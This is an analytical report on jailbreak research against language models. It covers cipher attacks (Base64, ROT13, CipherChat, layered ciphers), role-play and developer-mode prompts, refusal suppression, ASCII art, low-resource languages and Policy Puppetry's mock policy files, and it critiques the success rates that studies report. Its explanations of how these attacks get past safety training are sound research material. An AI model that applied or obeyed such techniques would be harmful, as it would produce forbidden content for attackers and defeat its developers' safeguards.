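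Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude refused every request under the main developer-mode prompt, and under two other role-play prompts it wouldn't even answer the unicorn question, as if it had learned to reject prompts of that type whatever they asked. (The researchers write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, but their table shows three successes for the developer-mode variant.) Training against one type of jailbreak seems to have left Claude open to the other, since Base64 still succeeded on 12 of the 32 requests.

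GPT-3.5 Turbo's limitations protected it from the Base64 attack. It gave unclear replies 91% of the time, and it also failed the unicorn question in Base64. A cipher attack only works if the model can read the cipher, so a more capable model can be easier to attack this way. ROT13 was still too hard for Claude, with 91% of replies unclear, and often for GPT-4, with 62%. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the model couldn't decode the request.

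As in Liu and colleagues' study, the results don't isolate the effect of the claim of authority. The developer-mode prompt also gave the model a personality, told it to ignore content policies and specified the label to put before its answers, and nobody tested a version without the claim.

A closer comparison uses a popular prompt from Jailbreak Chat that tells the model to play an adviser with no remorse or ethics. As a user message, it never succeeded with GPT-4, but when the researchers put the same instructions in the system prompt, 53% of requests succeeded. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 66% to 88%. An ordinary chat user can't write the system prompt, so this is an effect of real authority, and merely claiming authority could have a much smaller effect. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to refuse this well-known text in user messages, where people normally pasted it.

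### Ablations and combinations

Wei and colleagues tested two attacks with ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to see whether that part matters. When they replaced the enthusiastic opening in prefix injection with "Hello!", its success rate with GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules in refusal suppression, so that the model should consider apologising, its success rate fell from 25% to zero. The drops were similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Claude, refusal suppression fell from 16% to zero, but prefix injection had not worked even before the change. These results mostly support the theory, because the altered prompts were about as long and as odd as the originals and differed mainly in whether they made a refusal unlikely.

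The Base64 ablations are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply. However, encoding only the request succeeded on three requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude, while encoding only the reply succeeded on two with GPT-4 and one with Claude. Encoding both clearly worked much better than encoding either alone. A model that decodes a request and answers in plain English can still give a familiar refusal.

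Combinations were the most successful attacks. Against GPT-4, adding techniques based on competing objectives to Base64 raised the success rate from 34% to 56%, and the most elaborate combination reached 94%. Against Claude, the best combination reached 84%. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, no combination exceeded 3%, because they all included Base64.

Some of this gain is expected simply because a combined attack has several chances to succeed. The simplest combination had three parts, which the researchers also tested separately. If the three had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 62% of requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude. The combined prompt succeeded on 56% with GPT-4 and 66% with Claude, so the parts clearly reinforced one another only with Claude.

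The most elaborate combination did about as well on the 317 new requests, at 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so the researchers hadn't merely fitted it to the curated set. They also report that, on every model, at least one attack worked for each of the 32 curated requests. Each request had 28 attempts to succeed, compared with only one for the plain baseline.

### The 2026 study of compound attacks

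In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa tested whether combining attack methods defeats defences that stop each method separately. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to follow an instruction hierarchy and to reason about safety before answering. Their attack combined a table contrasting good and bad examples, an expert role for the model and a demand that it rate its own answer. They report that the success rate rose from 14.3% with a single method to 71.4% with the combination.

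These percentages are shares of seven categories of harm. The contrast table alone succeeded in one category and the full attack in five. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each category but don't explain how many had to work for the category to count. They also give no results for the expert role or the self-rating alone, so it is unclear whether the model resisted each element by itself.

The expert role is the element closest to a claim of authority, but it contributed little. Adding it to the contrast table raised the count from one category to two, and when the contrast table was already combined with self-rating, adding it left the count at five. None of the combinations included a cipher.

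Shida and colleagues attribute the result to overload, arguing that the extra tasks use up reasoning the model would otherwise use for safety and for ranking its instructions. They didn't measure this reasoning, and their prompts contained no conflicting instructions to rank. They also present the result as evidence for mismatched generalization, although by their own definitions an educational pretext is a case of competing objectives. The study adds one more example, on one model, of a combination that outperformed one of its parts, but it provides little evidence about the cause.

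### What the researchers could not see

Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or weights of GPT-4 and Claude, so they could not confirm that safety training lacked Base64 or that Anthropic had trained Claude on role play. They describe their confirmation of the theory as indirect and call for open replications. The success of attacks built on the theory is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because someone with a different theory might have built the same attacks.

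*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by training small models on artificial data that the researchers controlled completely. Each input paired a task with the material to perform it on, as "design" can be paired with "bicycle" or "bomb". Some pairings counted as unsafe, and safety training taught the models to answer these with a blank token. To imitate mismatched generalization, the researchers gave some tasks a second name that never appeared in safety training. To imitate competing objectives, they mixed a safe task with an unsafe one.

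Both attacks worked, so each failure can occur when the gap or conflict is there by design. The researchers then looked at activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. Safety training had pushed the activations for safe and unsafe inputs into separate clusters. For an input with activations a, they computed

τ = ‖a − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a − μ_safe‖

where μ_unsafe and μ_safe are the averages of the two clusters. A positive τ means that the input lies nearer to the safe cluster. The stronger the jailbreak, the more its activations resembled those of safe inputs, and the change that safety training had made to the weights barely affected them. Jain and colleagues found the same separation between ordinary safe and unsafe requests in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models.

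In these small models, the successful attacks seem to have kept the response to harm from starting. The term "competing objectives" suggests a different process, in which the model registers the harm but another aim then outweighs it. The finding may not apply to prefix injection on a large model, because the artificial attacks mixed two tasks and did not force the model to begin its response with particular words.

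### Why scale alone is not expected to help

Wei and colleagues argue that neither failure will disappear as models grow. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, and the trade-off exists at any size. Mismatched generalization may get worse as models grow, since safety training has to cover each new ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow Base64, but GPT-4 could, and the researchers suggested that GPT-5 might manage ROT13. Combining techniques makes coverage even harder, since ten techniques that work together in any selection give 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, possible attacks.

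The paper's own results are less one-sided, since GPT-4 resisted the developer-mode and other role-play prompts better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But GPT-4 had also received more safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

Later studies have measured the correlation between model size and attack success, which can range from −1 to 1. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested many small models and found almost no correlation on average (0.11). But larger models were more vulnerable to two methods that rely on the model understanding a meaningful prompt (0.44 and 0.50), which resembles the Base64 result. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) ran conversational attacks on ten frontier models and found a correlation of −0.12. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a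 correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which would mean that larger models were safer, but with so few models the result was not statistically significant.

These figures are consistent with the claim that making a model larger does not by itself make it safer, but they don't test it directly because the models also differ in safety training. A direct test would compare versions of one model at several sizes, all trained on the same safety data.

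### Safeguards as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues conclude in *Jailbroken* that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". A classifier that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request or answer written in it, and human reviewers have the same difficulty. They expected the gap between models and safeguards to widen as models learn subtler ways of hiding content, and as attackers use models to find new disguises. When they asked Claude to rewrite requests in a form it could later reconstruct, it sometimes chose Base64 without any hint. GPT-4 once produced Spanish with symbols in place of letters.

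Two years later, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard design, the solver must square a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. The maker can take a shortcut by using the prime factors of N. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that otherwise looks innocent. A model that runs long enough solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. If such puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

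The theorem shows that some models can't be protected by a fast prompt filter. It doesn't show that today's chatbots are among them, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. They also prove that, for some models and some definitions of harm, a filter on the answers fails even if it runs longer than the model does, so matching the model's computing power is not always enough.

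There are also practical objections to parity. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that filters have to decide quickly and cheaply, and a filter as large as the model could double the cost of each answer. Ball and colleagues add that a filter that capable would itself need safety training, and if developers could trust the result, they might as well use it in place of the original model.

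One way around this is to have the model do the checking. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o1 model the text of its safety rules and trained it to reason about them before answering. In the published example, a user sends a ROT13 request about avoiding the police, with instructions worded almost identically to those in the 2023 experiment. The model decodes the request, recognises the trick and refuses. Wei and colleagues were right that later models would be able to read ROT13, but in this example that ability helped the model refuse.

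OpenAI chose that example, and a ROT13 prompt that had been public for over a year would have been easy to prepare for. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found o1 safer overall but still vulnerable to requests rewritten as mathematics. Mismatched generalization would predict this result for a disguise that safety training had not yet covered. Familiar disguises have since become much less effective. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) recorded success rates below 0.2% for a set of fixed encodings, ciphers and role-play templates on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Attacks that kept rewriting the prompt after each refusal succeeded 8.5% and 5.0% of the time, respectively.

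## CipherChat and the move from known codes to invented ones

In the Base64 experiment, Wei and colleagues used a code that GPT-4 already knew and gave few instructions. A month later, in August 2023, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) described CipherChat, which explains a cipher to the model and then holds the whole exchange in it. Other researchers soon invented their own ciphers because models had begun to refuse requests in familiar codes.

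A harmful request in cipher can have three outcomes. The model cannot decode it, decodes it and refuses, or decodes it and complies. Only compliance counts towards the attack success rate. If d is the share of requests that the model decodes, and c is the share of decoded requests that it answers, then

success rate = d × c

An attack has a 20% success rate against a model that decodes 20% of requests and answers all of those, and also against one that decodes every request and answers 20% of them. The first model, like GPT-3.5 Turbo in the Base64 experiment, is protected only by its poor decoding. The formula assumes that a model never complies with a request it failed to decode, which is only roughly true.

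### How CipherChat works

A CipherChat prompt has three parts before the request. The first gives the model the role of an expert in the cipher and tells it to communicate only in that cipher. The second explains how the cipher works. The third gives three sample exchanges, written in the cipher, in which harmful questions get harmful answers. These samples help the model learn the cipher and also set a pattern of answering without refusing. The researchers encode the request, and a simple program decodes the reply.

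For English, Yuan and colleagues tested a Caesar cipher with a key of three, Morse code, Atbash (which reverses the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "xzg") and ASCII, a standard that assigns a number to each character. For Chinese, they used four standard ways of representing characters as numbers: GBK, ASCII, UTF and Unicode. They took 199 questions in each of 11 areas from a Chinese safety benchmark, translated them into English and gave them to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to label the answers as safe or unsafe. On crime questions, its labels matched those given by humans 96.3% of the time on average, but they did not check the other ten areas.

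The most effective English cipher, ASCII, produced unsafe answers 23.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on GPT-4, averaged over the 11 areas. The most effective Chinese cipher, Unicode, did so 17.4% and 45.2% of the time.

These averages are a poor measure of jailbreaking because a model has no reason to refuse many of the questions. One asks whether using a mobile phone for a long time is bad for the eyes, and another asks what to do when someone is rude. An answer to such a question is unsafe if it is insulting or cruel, and the sample exchanges gave the model examples of both. The rates of unsafe answers were close to 100% for insults, unfairness and mental health. The questions about crime are closer to real requests for forbidden help, and GPT-4 answered only 10.7% of them unsafely in Chinese Unicode, compared with an average of 45.2% for that cipher.

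The crime questions are also the only ones for which the researchers checked whether the replies made sense. They counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the question, so a relevant refusal was valid too. The table gives the English results. The validity figures come from 50 replies per cipher, and a dash means that almost no replies were usable.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unsafe | GPT-4, valid | GPT-4, unsafe |
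|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain question with unsafe samples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Atbash | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| SelfCipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from three of the four real ciphers because it couldn't use them. With ASCII, it gave valid replies about half the time. If we treat validity as a rough measure of d, c was about 78% (37.2/48) for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore no more likely than GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer a question it had decoded, and possibly less likely. It gave more unsafe answers because it decoded more questions. The study's title is right about these two models if "smart" means able to read the cipher.

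Models that could read a cipher didn't always comply with requests written in it. Yuan and colleagues also tested ASCII on Anthropic's Claude 2, and 96% of its replies were valid while none were unsafe. This is consistent with the model decoding the requests and refusing them.

### SelfCipher

SelfCipher, the last row of the table, uses no encoding. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert in a "Cipher Code" and that the conversation will take place in it, but the samples, question and answer are all in plain language. Yuan and colleagues report that SelfCipher did better than the real ciphers in almost all cases. On crime questions, however, it came first in only two of the four combinations of model and language, and the Caesar cipher was slightly ahead on GPT-4 in English. A prompt without a cipher still did about as well as the best prompts with one, so the encoding may not be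 why CipherChat worked.

The researchers removed parts of the prompt to find out which ones mattered. These are the rates of unsafe answers from GPT-4 to the English crime questions:

| What came with the question | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions and unsafe samples | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Unsafe samples only | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
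| Role instructions only | – | – | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Role instructions and harmless samples | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

SelfCipher needs both parts. The unsafe samples alone gave 1.0%, the role instructions alone gave 3.0%, and together they gave 70.9%.

Without the role instructions, the same kind of unsafe samples produced unsafe answers 1.0% of the time in plain English and between 53% and 61% of the time in the real ciphers. This is the best evidence in the study that encoding has an effect of its own. The bottom row, where all the samples are harmless, adds to it, since Morse prompts still succeeded 39.7% of the time and Caesar prompts 25.6%. But ASCII, the cipher with the highest average, fell to 2.0%, so nearly all of its effect depended on showing the model unsafe answers.

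Yuan and colleagues suggest that SelfCipher works because language models have a "secret cipher" of their own, which the prompt brings out. Their evidence is that replacing "Cipher Code" with "English" cut the rate of unsafe answers from 70.9% to 1.0%, and the equivalent change in Chinese cut it from 53.3% to 9.6%. In a single example, a made-up word and the phrase "fake language" worked as well as "cipher", while "human language" led to a refusal.

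This shows that the wording matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence for a secret cipher, because GPT-4 replied in ordinary English. A simpler explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that safety training took place in natural language, and telling the model it is using something else makes that training less likely to apply. SelfCipher would then be a form of role play supported by unsafe examples. It isn't a cipher attack as this report uses the term, and a safety classifier could read both sides of the conversation. Its effect also varied widely between models. In a smaller test, it produced unsafe answers 70% of the time on Falcon 180B, 6% on Claude 2 and 0% on the largest Llama 2 model, though the website hosting the Llama model may have added its own safety instructions.

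CipherChat failed with one kind of cipher, a random substitution of letters for other letters. The models could not use it, even with more than ten samples. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the models knew Caesar and Morse from pretraining but could not learn a new alphabet from a prompt. Later models can learn one, but in 2023 this limited attackers to codes that the developers also knew.

### Invented and layered ciphers

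By then Base64, the best-known code, had lost most of its effect. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested it on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with 520 harmful requests. It succeeded on 0.19% of them, and GPT-4 refused almost all the rest. Wei and colleagues had measured a 34% success rate on a version from a few weeks earlier, with a different set of requests. Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protection against Base64. If so, the protection was narrow, because CipherChat's ASCII prompts worked on the June version.

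Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, therefore looked for ciphers that safety training was unlikely to include. They first built CipherBench, a test that uses only harmless text to measure decoding on its own. It has ten ciphers in three groups: common ones such as Base64 and ROT13, uncommon ones such as spelling each word backwards, and new ones. One new cipher places letters in a grid and replaces each letter with the chessboard coordinates of its square, so "cat" becomes "c1 a1 e4". Another swaps words for unrelated words and supplies a list of the swaps.

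GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash together decoded 44.7% of the items in common ciphers, 24.6% in uncommon ones and 16.3% in new ones. Base64 was the easiest at 61.3%. Half of the items were strings of random characters, and the decoding rate on these was about 23 percentage points lower than on ordinary sentences. The models evidently used the likely wording of a sentence as well as the cipher's rule, which is useful for reading a badly decoded request.

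Handa and colleagues then encoded 50 harmful requests, adding a sentence to each that nudged the model towards an unsafe answer. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of requests decoded and the second is the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The layered cipher, which encodes the request twice, worked best on GPT-4o.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
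|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cipher, nudge only | – / 0% | – / 8% | – / 48% | – / 66% |
| Base64 | 100% / 10% | 86% / 46% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 16% |
| ROT13 | 98% / 24% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 6% |
| Reversed words | 94% / 40% | 8% / 66% | 14% / 32% | 2% / 32% |
| Grid | 42% / 36% | 0% / 10% | 2% / 8% | 0% / 14% |
| Word substitution | 98% / 40% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 90% / 88% |
| Layered cipher | 92% / 78% | 2% / 24% | 8% / 46% | 0% / 46% |

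GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request and answered a tenth of them, so c was 10%. It was about 24% for ROT13, 41% for word substitution and 85% for the layered cipher. Since d stayed above 90% for all four, the differences come almost entirely from how often the model refused requests it had decoded. Handa and colleagues conclude that developers had trained their models on the common codes. They also cite higher success rates in earlier studies, but those studies used other models, requests and judges. The rise in GPT-4o's c from the most familiar code to the least familiar is better evidence, and mismatched generalization predicts it.

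Their main claim is that models that decode better are more vulnerable. The layered cipher results support this, because GPT-4o was the only model that could read the cipher reliably, and the attack succeeded far more often on it than on any other model. The smaller models often complied without a cipher. With the nudge alone, the two Llama models complied with 48% and 66% of the requests, and adding the layered cipher lowered one rate slightly and the other by 20 points.

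Word substitution is a fairer comparison, since all four models could decode it. Attacks using it succeeded least often against GPT-4o and most often against the smallest model. Handa and colleagues also found that when two models decoded equally well, the one they believed to be larger was usually safer. So a stronger model has a higher d on hard ciphers, which exposes it to attacks that weaker models cannot decode, but it may have a lower c on any cipher that both can decode.

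Some results do not fit the formula. Gemini decoded 8% of the requests with reversed words, but the attack succeeded on 66%. After reading some of the replies, the researchers found that models could decode part of a sentence and infer the rest. The judge may also have widened the gap, because it only labelled replies as safe or unsafe, so a harmful reply to a misread request could count as a success.

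### Twenty-one ciphers on twelve models

The models discussed so far all date from before 2025, and the success rates against them are now of historical interest. *MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models that were among the best available in May 2025. It used 21 ciphers, including Base64, Morse, anagrams and riddles whose answer is the hidden word. It encoded only the sensitive words in each request and left the rest in plain English, which makes decoding much easier than in CipherChat, where the whole question was encoded. The requests were the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests that Yong and colleagues had also used, and each was sent once in every cipher.

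Most of the 21 ciphers succeeded less than 70% of the time, but on every model without a separate reasoning stage, at least one succeeded on more than 93% of the requests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, mostly resisted better, though DeepSeek's R1 did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted best, but at least one cipher still succeeded on 45% of the requests. Chen and colleagues think the more resistant models decode the request in their reasoning and then refuse, as o1 did in OpenAI's ROT13 example.

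These figures count a request as a success if any of 21 tries worked. If every cipher had the same, independent chance of success, a rate of 2.8% each would produce a combined rate of 45%, and 12% each would produce 93%. The ciphers tended to succeed on overlapping sets of requests, so the real average rates must have been higher. Even so, the combined figure measures what a persistent attacker could get, and is a poor guide to how well any one cipher works.

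Chen and colleagues sorted failures in nearly the same way as the three outcomes. A failed reply was a refusal, a response to a wrongly decoded request, or "too general", offering advice such as gathering materials and drawing a plan, which would apply to almost any project. In a second test with up to ten tries per request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed mostly by refusing. Falcon3-10B, a much smaller open model, had a more mixed set of failures. By 2025, then, the leading commercial models could usually read the ciphers, and their safety depended on whether they refused.

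As with SelfCipher, the second test showed that the rest of the prompt can greatly affect the success rate. The standard prompt included some harmless extra questions. Without them, the success rate within ten tries fell from 60% to 13% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose from 68% to 72% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompts were otherwise the same, so the ciphers alone don't explain Gemini's 60%.

### Drawn words and rare languages

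A request can be very unlike the examples in a model's safety training without being in cipher. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents the sensitive word as ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters, in a sentence that is otherwise plain English. A person can easily read the word, but a language model receives it as a long run of symbols and spaces.

The models were bad at reading such pictures. GPT-4 identified 25% of single letters and digits, and 3% of strings of two to four characters. The attack still succeeded on 52% of 50 requests, averaged over five models from 2023, compared with 1% for the plain requests. Only answers with the highest harm score counted as successes. The 52% comes from allowing several styles of lettering per request, and the best single style succeeded on 36%. Jiang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess the missing word from the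 rest of the sentence, even when the picture hides it well enough to avoid a refusal.

If that is right, a model can get better at decoding without becoming less safe. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on ASCII art until its accuracy rose from 10% to 72%, and the share of answers with the highest harm score fell from 72% to 64%. That difference is only four requests and may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that models that decode better are always more vulnerable.

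Translation into a language with little training data exploits a similar gap. Yong and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. They labelled each reply by hand as a bypass, a rejection or unclear, which corresponds closely to complying, refusing and failing to decode:

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
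| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

Guarani had the lowest success rate of the four rare languages, but GPT-4 refused only 18.3% of the Guarani requests. Most of the rest failed because GPT-4 misunderstood them, merely translated them or produced nonsense. When its replies to the Hmong requests were clear, GPT-4 complied 86% of the time. At least one of the four languages worked on 79% of the requests, a figure that again counts the best of several tries. In widely used languages such as Italian and Arabic, GPT-4 refused more than 90% of the time.

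Translation alone has since lost most of its effect. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 harmful requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven commercial models, most of them from 2024. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Conversations that gradually led up to the request succeeded much more often, but on average they worked at least as well in English, so the rare language wasn't the cause.

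### Why the outcomes are hard to tell apart

The three outcomes are easier to define than to observe, since most refusals don't show whether the model decoded the request. The clearest case of decoding and refusing comes from *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which some models wrote their refusals in the invented cipher and named what they would not help with.

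A model that refuses everything that looks encoded would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. To check for this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open models both harmful and harmless requests in which lookalike symbols replaced the letters. All four refused at least 91% of the harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both kinds, although it could read the symbols when asked to. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones, so its refusals depended at least partly on what was being asked.

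Zhang and colleagues also put plain text inside the same instructions to separate the effect of the symbols from that of the surrounding prompt. The prompt was the main reason two of the models had more trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while for a third it was the symbols. In CipherChat, whether the encoding or the surrounding prompt accounted for successful attacks depended on the cipher.

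Measuring decoding separately doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model may refuse to decode harmful text. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models only to decode a text, not to act on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet perfectly decoded 99% of harmless texts in a Caesar cipher, but only 64% of harmful instructions. For GPT-4o the figures were 90% and 76%. The harmless texts also differed in length and style, but the gap for Claude is large enough to suggest that some of its failures were refusals. A decoding rate measured on harmful requests, as in the study of invented ciphers, may therefore understate how well a model can decode.

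Automatic scoring can hide the difference between a refusal, a misunderstanding and real help. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a test of 17 systems in which a program decoded every reply, including those not written in cipher. Decoding turns a plain English reply into nonsense, which the judge then marks as not complying, whatever the reply originally said.

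A fourth possibility is that a model can decode the request but doesn't do so when it answers. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested ten open models with 200 harmful requests in Arabic and the same requests in Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters and digits. The refusal rate fell from 93.2% to 25.4%, but only 5.0% of the Arabizi replies addressed the request, while 64.2% were about something else. The results were similar for Hindi in Latin letters and for English with digits in place of some letters. Across all versions, including the originals, 1.0% of the replies contained specific harmful content.

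Bin Safi tested whether the models failed to refuse requests in Arabizi because they couldn't read them. The test showed a model a request with four similar possible meanings and recorded which one the model gave the highest probability. The model wrote no reply, so it couldn't refuse. Qwen3-4B chose correctly 78.5% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Yet it refused only 5% of the same kind of requests in Arabizi, compared with 94% in Arabic. Picking a meaning from a list is easier than decoding from scratch, so this may overstate what the model could read. But when Bin Safi had models first rewrite each request in its original script and then answer their own version, refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. For Gemma 3 4B on the Hindi requests, the refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%.

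The largest model in the study, Gemma 3 27B, handled Arabizi best without help. It refused 74% of the requests, more than any other model, but it also had the highest share of specific harmful answers in Arabizi, at 4.0%.

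## Policy Puppetry: prompts written to look like system policy

In CipherChat, the instructions around the cipher sometimes mattered as much as the cipher itself. Policy Puppetry, a later attack, depends even more on the surrounding text. The attacker writes a prompt that looks like a policy or configuration file, the kind of file that tells a program what to allow. McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) announced the attack in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, published on 24 April 2025 on the website of their employer, HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems. They claimed that one such template worked on every major model.

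### How the attack combines authority and encoding

A configuration file is a list of settings. Two harmless lines of one might read:

language = Spanish
max_length = 200 words

This is the INI format. Two other common formats are XML, which puts each setting inside named tags, and JSON, which uses braces and quotation marks. A Policy Puppetry prompt copies the look of such a file, but the attacker invents the settings, which describe the model's own behaviour, such as the mode it is in and the kinds of reply it may give. According to McCauley and colleagues, the prompt doesn't have to follow the rules of any real format, as long as the model can interpret it as policy. They also shortened the prompt to about 200 tokens with little loss of effect.

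The simplest demonstration used a healthcare chatbot whose system prompt told it to answer every request for medical advice with a fixed refusal. A policy-style message written for that chatbot got it to produce a treatment plan. This bypassed the developer's rule but not the model's safety training, so the demonstration is closer to a prompt injection than to a jailbreak.

To get content that safety training does forbid, the researchers added role play and leetspeak. The role-play settings describe a fictional scene in which a character gives the forbidden information. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits that look similar, so that "cat" becomes "c47". The template asks for part of the answer in leetspeak. The researchers found that putting the request in leetspeak as well gave more consistent results for the most serious requests and the more advanced models.

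The full version therefore combines privilege escalation with a cipher. It is privilege escalation because the text is written to look like rules set by someone with control over the model. The sudo and developer-mode prompts of 2023 described a privileged mode explicitly, whereas here the format implies one. The cipher is mild, since leetspeak is common online and easy to read. Both failures of safety training probably contribute. Settings that rule out refusals create competing objectives, like refusal suppression in the *Jailbroken* experiment, and a leetspeak request inside a mock configuration file is an unusual input that safety training may not cover.

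The announcement doesn't show which part of the prompt matters most, because the researchers published no version with the role play or the leetspeak removed. Role play was already a successful technique by itself.

### Why a format can carry authority

A real configuration file has authority because a program reads it from a place that the operating system protects. In a chat, the same text is just more tokens, and whether the model treats it as authoritative depends only on learned associations.

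Those associations could come from pretraining, where configuration files often appear next to code and documentation that match them. They could also come from later training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much modern training data consists of conversations divided into roles, in which the model almost always follows the system prompt. Models therefore learn to defer to privileged text even from data not designed to teach this. Developers often write real system prompts as lists of rules in tagged sections, so a model may learn to obey text that looks like a system prompt as well as text officially labeled as one.

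Ye and colleagues built role probes that provide some evidence for this. Besides finding that style can outweigh labels, they tested 212 ways of presenting one command inside a web page and ranked them by how strongly the probes registered the command as the user's. Presentations that stated in plain text that the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5%. The researchers then made 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent to leak a private file. The success rate was 2% in the group with the weakest probe readings for the user role and 70% in the group with the strongest.

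For the system role, however, the probes responded mostly to where the text appeared. Text that came early in the input registered as system text, and adding genuine system labels later made no difference. A mock policy that follows a long system prompt may therefore not register as system text, and could work for some other reason, such as the role play. The attacks that Ye and colleagues analysed with the probes imitated the user or the model's own reasoning, so it is still unknown whether a model mistakes a mock policy for a system prompt.

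The format is also practical for attackers because it uses normal characters, such as brackets and equals signs, which a chatbot couldn't block without becoming much less useful to programmers. By contrast, providers of closed models control the reserved markers that separate roles, so ordinary users can't insert them.

### What HiddenLayer published

McCauley and colleagues listed 21 models and marked the attack as effective on all of them:

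| Provider | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 Preview, GPT-4.1, o1*, o3-mini* |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* |
| Microsoft | Copilot |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5 72B |
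| Mistral AI | Mixtral 8x22B |

The asterisks mark three models that needed "minor adjustments" to the part of the template that holds the request. The published examples of these adjustments are considerably longer than the originals. By the researchers' account, the unmodified template therefore worked on 18 of the 21 models.

McCauley told the technology site TechSpective that the team found the prompt while working on GPT-4o and was surprised when it worked on practically all the other models (*One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards*, 2025). If the researchers didn't tune the prompt to those models, its success suggests that the models shared a weakness.

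But the table has only a "Yes" for each model. The announcement does not report success rates, the number of requests or tries, the rule for judging answers or the results for the same requests sent without the jailbreak. It lists four example requests and shows screenshots of harmful output from seven models. It does none of the three things Nguyen and colleagues recommend for jailbreak studies: defining success explicitly, matching the number of responses when comparing attacks and checking judges against human ratings.

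Without the number of tries, readers can't tell from a "Yes" how often the attack works. With enough tries, even an attack that usually fails could produce a "Yes" for every model in the table.

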